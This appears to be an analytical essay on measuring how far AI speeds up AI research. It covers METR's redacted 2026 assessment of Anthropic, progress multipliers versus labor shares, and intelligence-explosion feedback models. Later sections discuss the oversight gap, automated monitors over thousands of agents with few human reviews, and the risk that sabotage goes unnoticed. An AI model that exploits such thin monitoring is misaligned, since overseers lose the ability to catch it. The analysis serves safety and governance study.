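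The company could separate the effects of algorithms and data by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, as Patel and Han did on a smaller scale. It could also run its new algorithms at last year's scale, as Davidson suggested. Records of when researchers made each discovery and when a model first used it would show whether a sudden improvement came from a backlog of earlier discoveries. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

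The middle column requires a model as well as data. In the example, algorithms and data would have improved by 3 doublings a year even without AI, up from 2 before, because the laboratory hired people, bought computers for experiments and spent more on data. The size of this increase depends on the return to each kind of spending and on how quickly the easy ideas are running out. The same published results would also fit other entries. If harder research had canceled out all the extra spending, the entry would be 2 and the multiplier 2.5. If the extra spending had been twice as effective as assumed, the entry would be 4 and the multiplier 1.25.

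## METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic

An analyst needs a company's private records to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. METR had access to many of Anthropic's records between August 12 and October 29, 2026. In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

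METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

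### What METR saw and what it could publish

The data on unreleased models were especially useful because outsiders can date a model only by its launch and never see the ones a company doesn't release. Anthropic told METR when each internal model had become available to most employees, so METR could put those models on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

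The assessment still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose whether a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. Losing the estimates of algorithmic progress is serious because the speed of that progress is the numerator of a progress multiplier. Readers have to rely on a trend in benchmark scores and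 METR's judgment.

### How much faster the scores rose

The published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give different answers.

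| Analysis | Observed acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for noise in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| An earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper slope, as fitted by dprkay | 1.6 to 1.7 |

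Mowshowitz explains that the newest internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Those models also made it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old speed. That was still a reasonable interpretation of the public models alone.

The internal models may not all add new information about the trend, though. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects that each is another version of its public counterpart. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, these two are closer to repeat measurements than to new evidence.

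METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the noise in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about the tasks. Such an index has to infer how hard its questions are, and few models have solved the hardest ones, so the upper end of the scale is uncertain.

Suppose a company gains 15 points in one year and 29 in the next. If every point represents the same amount of progress, its progress has sped up 1.9-fold. If a point in the upper range represents only 0.57 times as much progress as one lower down, the acceleration is 1.1-fold, and if it represents 1.5 times as much, the acceleration is 2.9-fold. Better measurements of the same models wouldn't show which assumption is right, because METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

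Including every developer's models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would mean 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to trust 1.9 over 1.4.

A third possibility follows from nostalgebraist's comparison of companies. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so a trend fitted to the whole industry would have a faster baseline and show less acceleration afterwards.

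Anthropic's progress before late 2025, which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow, and that would exaggerate the later speedup. For example, if its normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, the same recent scores would give an acceleration of 1.6.

**The choice of models.** When dprkay left out the Mythos models, which are larger than the Opus models, the remaining models' scores rose by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos scores rose by 27 to 29. Both trends can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos. If so, part of the recent rise in Opus scores is temporary.

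Nearly every analysis shows some acceleration, but the scores alone can't distinguish a modest speedup from a doubling.

### From observed acceleration to a multiplier

METR's overall conclusion is a judgment based on both the AECI and the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the baseline pace in October 2026, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. An outsider who doubts the AECI has less reason than METR to believe in a doubling, because METR also has the redacted evidence.

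METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at that point. Together, the two judgments imply a progress multiplier if we read the 80% as a share of the extra speed.

If Anthropic's old overall pace was 1, its present pace is 2, and AI supplies 0.8 of the gain. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes overall progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast. The progress multiplier excludes training compute, which METR is confident didn't cause the speedup. If compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, compute still supplies 0.5 and algorithms now supply 1.5. Without AI's 0.8, algorithms would supply 0.7, so the progress multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1.

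The next table repeats this for the low and high ends of METR's range. It also includes a lower AI share of 44%, which follows from an argument about experiment compute discussed below.

| Observed acceleration | AI's share of it | Overall progress, compared with no AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 44% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
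| 3 | 44% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With AI's share at 44%, even a tripling of the overall pace gives a multiplier of only 1.5. The multiplier therefore depends on whether the 80% figure is right, and that figure has the least public evidence behind it of any part of METR's assessment.

### Is AI responsible for 80% of the speedup?

In interviews, researchers gave a plausible account of how AI helps. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The speedup so far seems to come mainly from AI helping people, so it could be large even while people still do the most important work.

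Anthropic's staff also estimated their own speedup in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra points out that this is close to the roughly tenfold uplift that might now be needed to double overall progress. The match is weaker if the staff were describing speed on tasks, because the gap between speed and value in METR's survey of technical workers would reduce 12 to between 6 and 8. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

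Several things besides AI could have sped up Anthropic's research. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

The timing is also a reason to doubt the 80% figure. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Yet METR's trend since October 2025 is a single straight line. If AI's contribution grew a lot over the year while the total stayed the same, the other contributions must have shrunk by about as much.

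That could have happened, since a new training method may give a large boost at first and then fade while AI takes its place. The line may also not be straight. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, and the scores are noisy enough to hide such a change. This would fit METR's account better, but the doubling would then be newer and less well established than the main analysis suggests.

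nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that Anthropic got the boost from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, would leave AI little part in the speedup. If the two companies' speedups had different causes, one might have expected the industry's best models to speed up twice and end up improving about four times as fast as before. Instead, each company sped up once.

METR already allows for a cause like this in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after its break, without much help from AI at first. A non-AI speedup can last for some time, so Anthropic's sustained pace isn't in itself good evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

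### Who gets the credit for more experiments

Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers but argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributes too much of the company's acceleration to AI. Researchers who come up with ideas faster need more compute to test them, so a company has a strong reason to increase experiment compute along with uplift. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute remains a possible one.

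Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If AI raises researcher uplift by a factor of *U* and the company also multiplies experiment compute by *U*, research effort rises by

$$U^{0.55} \times U^{0.45} = U$$

Labor accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in doublings, and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% combines the two, AI's own share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli therefore concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

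The calculation assumes that the company increases compute in proportion to uplift. In this formula, that is the best policy if the price of compute stays constant and further progress is worth as much to the company as before. But a company can't always get more chips at the same price, and it can't use the chips running experiments to train models or serve customers. Suppose uplift reached 4 but Anthropic had only twice the experiment compute it would have had anyway. Labor would then account for 71% of the gain, and AI's share of the acceleration would be 57%.

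Public figures don't show how much Anthropic increased its experiment compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic could clearly afford more experiments, but this spending also includes the cost of serving customers. Rapid growth in compute also contributed to Anthropic's earlier pace of progress, so experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster than before.

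METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, an account of everything AI caused would include the purchase. A progress multiplier compares two laboratories with the same computers, so it excludes the purchase. METR's 80% could be right for everything AI caused, while the share relevant to a multiplier is closer to half.

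### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had taken a more cautious position in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which covered the period to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases.

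METR also read a private version of the report, which was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa recounts that, by METR's arithmetic, one leading indicator in the private version implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR thought the public version would have been more informative if it had given the speedup as roughly 2 instead of below 2.

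METR's criticism seems right. Nobody can measure research speed accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, when choices about the AECI alone can move an estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had a reason for putting the figure below 2, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. But readers of the public version couldn't have known that the company considered a doubling plausible. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from about June, had described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. Either Anthropic's estimate rose quickly after that, or the two documents used different measures.

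In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so a company that was near a twofold speedup and still speeding up could cross the threshold before its measured speed had doubled.

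Estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the development of Claude Opus 5.5, but did not try to check compliance with any particular threshold. Mowshowitz reports that the model's system card put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

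In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted material. Cotra argued that overall progress had doubled and that AI was a plausible cause, which are the two main conditions of Anthropic's policy. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which supports another condition, that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

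Cotra's reading is reasonable if the policy's expected rate is the old trend carried forward. If it is instead the rate the same laboratory would reach without AI, METR's central figures fall short of the threshold, because AI makes overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old speed to meet the threshold, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

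The historical condition is also uncertain, because the policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest extended rate, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If three successive model generations in that period improved by 18 points a year, the target would be 36 points a year, and the recent rate of 29 would fall short. METR's estimate also measures progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities in aggregate.

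By November 12, Anthropic had gone further than its filing and announced that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The announcement therefore didn't establish whether progress had already doubled in July or October.

### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

METR acknowledges that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since a document meant to warn about acceleration could otherwise cause more of it. But redacting the details also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how many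 of the redactions were necessary.

Mowshowitz defends the assessment by arguing that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and implies that the full case is stronger. This argument deserves some weight, because METR knew how weak the AECI evidence was and still settled on a doubling. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may therefore support a doubling but fall well short of proving it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version. If Congress kept it confidential, someone else could check METR's reasoning without Anthropic's competitors seeing the evidence.

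METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also recognized that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. It is hard to say which way such pressures would push the estimate, since a company might prefer a low number if it were worried about regulation but be happy with a high one if it were about to sell shares.

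Anthropic runs the AECI and could choose benchmarks on which its models do well, so some critics may distrust it. nostalgebraist, who doubts METR's explanation of the acceleration, also finds Anthropic's break in the public ECI, without using any internal models. The break is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's index, though this doesn't confirm its size. The index has another weakness, which independent management wouldn't fix. Anthropic's models now solve most of the questions on many of the benchmarks, so the hardest remaining questions have a large effect on the result.

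The small number of models is a harder objection to answer. dprkay suggests the apparent change in slope could be noise that happens to match what people already expected. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes pure noise unlikely if its model of the scores is right, but the interval doesn't account for the model being wrong. Further releases will help, particularly if Anthropic dates its internal models consistently. After a year, a rate of 29 points per year would be easy to tell apart from a rate of 15.

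The last problem, which more releases won't fix, is that the tasks have clear answers. For this reason, METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and it considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Progress on such tasks could still feed back into research, since much of the work of testing an idea is writing code that either runs or doesn't. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic's models could double their rate of improvement on the index without improving any faster at making those decisions.

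## Whether a multiplier tracks self-acceleration better than a labor share

METR estimated a progress multiplier, which measures speed. In September 2026, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic published a labor share, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. We can therefore compare the two measures at one company over the same few months.

### Anthropic's automation index

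To calculate a labor share, someone has to list the work and decide how much of each item to credit to AI. Epoch AI tried this for a typical frontier AI company. It divided the research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, as economists do with other jobs, and rated from 0 to 5 how far it thought current AI had automated each task. It drew the list from published research and brainstorming, and asked readers to point out anything missing.

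Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies a scale of this kind to the company's own work. Claude collaborates with a person at level 3, leads the work at level 4, and works with full autonomy at level 5. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, the figure in the headline of Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). According to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

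Between 64% and 74% of the work was at level 3, just below the level that counts as leading. If the raters had put a tenth of that work one level higher, the headline figure would have been about 33%.

Claude did much of the rating. If it always exaggerated its own part by the same amount, the level would be wrong but the trend would still be informative. A change of rater would be worse, because it could distort the trend. If a newer Claude rated the August work and was more likely to call it "led", part of the rise since February would come from the rater, and that part could be large because so much of the work was borderline. Anthropic could check this by having one model rate both months. PyTorchKR's summary also lists what outsiders would need to trust the index, including a common method for all companies and a check of the rating model by a third party or another company's model.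 Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff have, and to let them monitor measures like this one.

Other ways of counting give very different shares for the same company in the middle of 2026.

| What is counted | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Research work on which Claude at least collaborates | More than 90% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | More than 80% |
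| Research work that Claude leads | 26% |
| Research work that Claude does with full autonomy | 0% |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself. It is three times the share of work led because a person can decide what to build, have Claude write all of it, and then check the result. That checking takes time, and as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, Anthropic called the resulting bottleneck a textbook case of Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI handles a fraction *p* of the work and does it *v* times as fast as people did, the whole job speeds up by

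$$U = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/v}$$

When AI handles 80% of a job instantly and for free, the job still gets only 5 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues propose headcount as an indirect measure of automation but warn that it can mislead. Until AI can do the entire job, it may make each employee more valuable, so a company could automate quickly while hiring more people.

### What self-acceleration requires

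*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI expands the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI. This loop can operate without causing runaway progress, because research also gets harder.

A short model shows how strong the feedback has to be. Let *m* be the progress multiplier, *A* the efficiency that algorithms have reached so far, and *β* the rate at which ideas get harder. *H* represents what the laboratory's people and computers would contribute without AI. Then

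$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \frac{m\,H}{A^{\beta}}$$

Self-acceleration means that progress speeds up because the AI has improved, so we hold *H* fixed. Progress then speeds up only while the multiplier *m* grows faster than $A^{\beta}$, where *A* is efficiency. If *β* is 1, the multiplier has to more than double each time efficiency doubles.

The table follows four laboratories that start with a multiplier of 2 and take six months to double their efficiency. For simplicity, the speed changes only at the end of each doubling.

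| Effect of each doubling on the multiplier | Multiplier after three doublings | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1.4 times higher | 5.7 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 |
| 2 times higher | 16 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2.8 times higher | 45 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

Only the laboratory in the last row accelerates. In the second row, the multiplier almost triples while progress slows to about a third of its original speed. A rising multiplier is therefore not enough to produce a runaway, and a high but constant one is even less sufficient. In practice, laboratories also hire people and buy computers, which raises *H*. If *H* doubled with every doubling of efficiency, the laboratory in the first row would hold a steady pace, twice as fast as it could go without AI, until its money ran out.

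This matters for interpreting METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling this year means companies may soon see a fourfold speedup and then an eightfold one. A single doubling can't support that forecast, since all four laboratories above start from the same multiplier. Linch also makes a better argument that because AI already speeds up research a great deal without being generally capable, more capable AI should speed it up further. That is a good reason to expect the multiplier to rise, but it doesn't settle whether the multiplier will outpace the growing difficulty of research.

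A constant speedup can still be dangerous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of AI that makes progress ten times as fast but never accelerates it further. The world would then get a decade of progress every year.

### Forethought's estimate and its critics

The multiplier's growth is hardest to predict while people and AI share the work. The case where AI does all of it is simpler. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labor doubles. Progress in this case therefore accelerates if the return to research (*λ*/*β* in the earlier notation) is above 1.

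The best-known attempt to test this condition is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. They compared growth in the efficiency of AI software with growth in the number of people working on it. They drew on Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, which has a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months and leaves out improvements made after the main training run. By another estimate, the cost of running a model of a given standard halved every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for software efficiency. They judged that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put the return above 1.

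The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers doubled every year. The return would then be 2 if efficiency doubled every 6 months and 1.5 if it doubled every 8 months. If efficiency doubled every 14 months, the slow end of the interval, the return would be 0.86 and the feedback would fade.

The estimate's main weakness is that it counts only people, although experiment compute was also growing and contributed to progress. Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, which include compute, give a return of only 1. The hurdle for self-acceleration may also be higher than 1. If AI supplies ever more labor while the computers stay the same, only the labor part of research effort grows. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, the return would then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need by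 enough to offset the shortage of computers, as Forethought thinks possible, the hurdle returns to 1. Tadepalli's range for the return includes both 1 and 1.8, so the historical data can't show whether AI research clears either hurdle.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reached a similar view from earlier studies of software. It said the returns might be high enough for a runaway, though the evidence was inconclusive, and recommended preparing for one.

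Ord criticizes the equation itself. In models like Forethought's, speed always scales as the same power of capability, so measuring the return once would be enough to predict whether a runaway will happen. But if the relationship can change shape, the returns over any limited period can neither confirm a runaway nor rule one out, because weak feedback now could be followed by strong feedback later, or the reverse. Ord still counts a measured return above 1 as limited evidence for a runaway. Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes a growing supply of AI labor of fixed quality and leaves out AI that becomes smarter. That omission may lead Forethought's model to understate the feedback.

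Ord adds the generation time, which these models usually omit. This is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, since an AI has to finish improving its successor before the successor can start work. In Forethought's simplest equation, capability becomes infinite by a finite date. That can't happen if every generation takes at least a month, however much each one improves on the last, though capability could still grow faster than exponentially for a long time. Forethought also lists training time as an obstacle, and expects more efficient algorithms to shorten it. Ord and Forethought disagree about how far it can shrink, and Ord thinks it is very unlikely to reach nearly zero.

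In a laboratory where people still do much of the work, one can test the condition directly by measuring the multiplier twice. Suppose it rises from 2 to 5 while algorithms become 4 times as efficient. If *β* is 1, the multiplier needed to grow fourfold but grew only 2.5-fold, so the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If *β* is 0.5, it needed only to double, so progress is self-accelerating. Even perfect measurements of the multiplier can't show which case holds without knowing *β*. A labor share can't be used in this test until someone has worked out how much that share speeds up research.

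### Three laboratories

Imagine three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

At Alder, AI leads 80% of the work, but people check the results so thoroughly that this work still takes three quarters as long as it did by hand. Researcher uplift is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), or 1.25. With a labor exponent of 0.55, the progress multiplier is only 1.13. One reader of Kwa's analysis described something like this in product development, where AI let the reader's team test more ideas but the team found good ones about as often as before.

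Birch is a version of the case Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, in which AI only chooses the experiments. Choosing them is a tenth of the work, but algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI.

At Cedar, AI leads half of the work, and the multiplier has been 2 for three years. Cedar has added just enough staff and computers to offset the growing difficulty of research, so the pace of research has also been constant.

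| Laboratory | Share led by AI | Progress multiplier | Alarm at a share of 50%? | Alarm at a multiplier of 2? | Self-accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 1.13 | Yes | No | Not so far |
| Birch | 10% | 3 | No | Yes | Depends on how fast the multiplier is rising |
| Cedar | 50% | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The multiplier does better here because it flags Birch, where a lot has changed, and not Alder, where little has. But it also flags Cedar, and it doesn't show whether Birch is at the start of a runaway or has had a single large gain.

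Anthropic in 2026 resembles either Birch or Cedar, depending on which share we use. If METR was right about the speedup and AI's part in it, the multiplier was about 2 in October. If we use the 26% of work that Claude led in August, Anthropic looks a little like Birch, with more speed than the share would suggest. It looks more like Cedar if we use the 80% of code that Claude wrote. Anthropic seems unlikely to be speeding up the way Birch does for now, because its models were still poor at improving on a researcher's good decisions. Its speed more plausibly comes from the large amount of work at level 3, where Claude helps and a person leads. METR (2026) had warned of this possibility in its review of Anthropic's February report.

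### How the measures compare

A multiplier tracks the risk of runaway self-acceleration more closely than a labor share does because it measures speed directly. Inferring speed from a labor share takes two uncertain steps, from work handed over to AI to time saved, and from time saved to better algorithms. Alder shows how much can be lost in these steps.

Whether the labor share or the multiplier gives the earlier warning depends on where the trigger is set. Between February and August, the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter. METR's published trend in capability scores stayed linear over the same months, so the share showed a change that the scores didn't. But METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's speed threshold by mid-July. The labor share would not have reached a trigger set at half of the work by August, but it would probably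 have reached one set at a tenth during the spring or summer.

The labor share looks more precise than the multiplier, but even a well-measured share leaves uncertain how much AI speeds up research. Reclassifying a tenth of the collaborative work changes Anthropic's figure for the share from 26% to 33%, whereas the plausible values for its multiplier run from about 1.2 to 2.8.

A labor share has the advantage of describing work that took place. An auditor can read a project's logs and argue about who led it, whereas a multiplier requires a comparison with the same project in a world without AI, for which there are no logs. But AI also changes which tasks there are to count, and this can distort the share. Suppose people lead 100 tasks a month and AI leads 25, for a share of 20%. The laboratory then has AI run 300 small checks that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share jumps to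 76%, although people lead as many tasks as they did before. Weighting tasks by their value would prevent this, but it would require estimating how much each task contributes to progress, which is nearly as hard as estimating a multiplier.

Companies could manipulate either measure. To report a low labor share, a company could have an employee approve each of the AI's plans and call the work a collaboration. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may also want to play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. To report a low multiplier, a company could assume that its researchers would have done very well without AI, which outsiders would struggle to disprove. The share is probably harder to falsify, since an auditor can re-rate a random sample of projects. Unlike changing an assumption about progress without AI, requiring more human approval might also improve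 safety a little, if the people approving the work actually read it.

The labor share stops being useful near full automation. By Amdahl's law, AI that does half the work can at most double researchers' speed, and the limit rises to 10-fold at 90%, 100-fold at 99% and 1,000-fold at 99.9%. The most dangerous stretch therefore falls within the last few percentage points, where rating errors are larger than the differences that matter. Reporting the share of work that people still do would help, because a fall from 2% to 1% is easier to recognize as a halving than a rise from 98% to 99%. But once people do nothing, AI's share stays at 100% whether the AI researchers work at twice human speed or 200 times human speed.

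Unlike a labor share, a multiplier has no ceiling, but its baseline becomes hard to define. After several years of automation, a laboratory's staff may no longer know how to do the research by hand, and the methods may make no sense without AI to carry them out. Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, sets a separate milestone for this stage, which is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. After that, the most practical measure may be Ord's generation time, which needs no comparison with people. A drop from six months to three per generation is easy to recognize, even if nobody can say how long the work would have taken without AI. Ord suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report generation time, particularly for pretraining and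 reinforcement learning.

### The case for counting labor

The best argument for the labor share is that it is available now. Anthropic has already published one, other companies could calculate theirs from records they keep, and outsiders could check a sample within weeks. METR's estimate of the speedup took eleven weeks and still had a wide range.

AI's share of the work may also have to rise before research can speed up much, because the work left to people limits uplift. A low share would then be reassuring, and a rising one would be an early sign that the limit was easing. This argument fails where AI improves the quality of research instead of saving time, as at Birch. It also fails if "led" is too strict a test, since Claude can save researchers many hours on projects they lead. A share that included collaborative work would avoid this problem, but at Anthropic it is already above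 90% and can't rise much further.

Unlike the multiplier, the labor share also bears on the danger that people lose track of what their AI systems are doing. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI produces more work to check, while the people who would check it become fewer or lose their detailed knowledge of the systems. It can also narrow the gap by freeing people to supervise and by leaving fuller records than human researchers do.

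According to PyTorchKR's summary of Anthropic's figures for August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform. Automated monitors covered all their actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. That may be enough if the monitors are good, but people depend on the monitors to flag the right cases. A progress multiplier would be the same if people had reviewed 50,000 cases a week. A speed measure misses a laboratory at Alder's stage, which could already have lost the ability to notice sabotage.

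Even for oversight, the share is only a rough guide. It doesn't show whether AI led the choice of a chart's colors or of what to train next. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a separate record of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. A share also mixes safety research with capabilities research. In one week of July, safety research used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but 12% of its computing power for AI-led research. When AI takes over more safety work, the share rises, but that work doesn't directly add to AI's self-acceleration.

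### Whether the two together predict better

In theory, AI's share of the labor can show which of two laboratories is about to speed up when their multipliers cannot. Suppose both laboratories have a researcher uplift of 2 and the same computers, and therefore the same multiplier. At the first, AI does half of the work instantly. At the second, AI does 90% of the work, 2.25 times as fast as people did. If a new model then doubles the AI's speed, uplift stays at 2 at the first laboratory, because all the remaining time is spent on work done by people, but rises to 3.3 at the second.

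Real figures can be combined in the same way. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, both two to three times the previous year's figures. Amdahl's law implies that Claude made the work it was used for about 2.25 times as fast. Uplift would have reached 2 if Claude's share of the work had then risen to 90% at the same speed, or 1.9 if its speed had doubled at the same share. These numbers are uncertain because they rest on employees' own impressions, but a forecaster with only the 50% figure couldn't have made either calculation.

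Chan and colleagues expect metrics to be most useful in combination because each can make up for another's weaknesses. This is plausible, but the argument rests on how the metrics are designed, and nobody has yet shown that combining them works at real laboratories. The public record contains two months of one company's automation index and one outside estimate of that company's speed.

A proper test would ask whether today's share improves a forecast of later progress that already uses today's multiplier:

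$$\text{speed in six months} = a + b\,(\text{multiplier now}) + c\,(\text{share now})$$

Analysts would fit *a*, *b* and *c* to earlier data and then predict periods left out of the fit. The share is worth including if it makes those predictions more accurate. Five companies reporting twice a year for two years would supply only 20 observations, and the effective number would be smaller because the companies all adopt similar models at similar times. Teams within a company would be a better source of data. A company with 50 research teams could record each team's share every month, give the teams new models at randomly staggered times, and see whether the teams with high shares gained more.

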